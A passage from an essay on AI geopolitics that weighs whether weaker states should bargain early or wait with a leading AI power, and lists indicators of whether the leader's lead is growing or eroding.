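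If the leader's advantage will shrink, an early bargain could lock weaker parties into bad terms. Europe got a much better deal from Intelsat once its own technology had improved. Weaker parties that wait also learn what AI is worth, avoid provoking the leader into replacing them, and may get better inspection tools.

Most middle powers can lose their leverage even if a decisive advantage is impossible. Nuclear weapons can protect China, Russia, France and Britain from conquest, but the Netherlands, Canada and Japan have none and would depend on an ally to use its own. No one would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over lost access to an AI model. The AI leader could therefore dictate trade terms, buy up industries and ignore its allies' wishes without defeating China's nuclear arsenal.

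Delaney makes a related distinction between a decisive advantage and an overwhelming one. A leader with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win a confrontation but could still suffer considerable losses, while a leader with an overwhelming advantage would suffer almost none. A leader with only a decisive advantage might leave a weaker country alone because a confrontation wasn't worth the losses. But the country's safety would then depend on how the leader weighed those losses, and AI could change that calculation.

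History is also an uncertain guide to whether the lead will erode, because AI, unlike the atomic bomb, helps its developers build the next version. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes from this that once AI does most of the research, the leader's advantage can only grow. This conclusion is too strong, because followers can copy, steal or download models and use them for their own research. But the lead is more likely to grow than erode if the leader closes off those routes and has far more chips.

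Suppose a weaker party can get a structural concession worth 10 today. If it waits, it can get one worth 15 if the lead erodes, but nothing if the lead grows. Waiting is then better only if the lead has more than a two-thirds chance of eroding.

The terms of today's deal can change that answer. If the weaker party can take the concession now and renegotiate it to a value of 13 if the lead erodes, it should wait only if erosion is more than 83% likely. But if the leader offers a promise that is worth 10 if the lead erodes and nothing if it grows, waiting is better whatever the odds, because the promise would be worthless in the bad case. The argument for haste therefore applies only to concessions that would keep their value if the lead grew.

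A government can also prepare without making demands, by registering chips, testing alternative models, agreeing on penalties with its allies and drafting the terms it wants. It loses little by doing this if the lead erodes, and it shortens the negotiation if the lead doesn't. If preparation cuts the negotiation from one year to six months, the government can wait six months longer before starting.

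### Signs that would show which case is right

Some events would be much more likely if the lead were growing than if it were eroding:

| What to watch | Suggests a growing lead | Suggests an eroding lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best open-weight models | Rises past a year on several kinds of test | Stays at a few months or falls, while companies still release their best models |
| Delay before release | Companies use their best models internally for many months | Internal and public models stay close |
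| Tests of automated research | AI matches new human methods without having seen them | Scores level off well below the human result |
| Pace of progress | One company or country accelerates much more than the rest | Followers accelerate by a similar amount |
| Chip supply | The leader stockpiles chips, or its own plants run without foreign machines | The leader keeps signing long contracts with foreign suppliers |
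| Disclosure | Developers redact more and refuse outside examiners | Developers agree to regular checks |
| Military balance | The leader can track submarines or stop most missiles | Nuclear forces remain easy to hide |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. A smaller gap between public models is good news only if the delay before release has not grown, so a government should look at both together. Long contracts with foreign suppliers could also mean that the leader is hurrying to buy what it needs before a break. Epoch AI plans to repeat its research test, and a series of results should be more useful than a single score.

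The leader's offers for cooperation are another good indicator of an ally's leverage, because they reflect what the leader knows about its own prospects. If Washington offers an ally less each year for the same machines or electricity, the ally's leverage is probably shrinking, whatever the benchmarks show. But the leader might be bluffing, so an ally should check whether its neighbours are getting worse offers too.

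Most of the clearer signs would also come late. By the time AI matches human researchers in Epoch AI's test, a weaker party might not have the four years it needs to negotiate and install controls. Governments could set earlier triggers and agree with allies on what each would start. For instance, they could open negotiations once open models fell six months behind on most tests, or once a leading company kept a much stronger model to itself for half a year. The lag in cybersecurity had already reached six months in October 2026.
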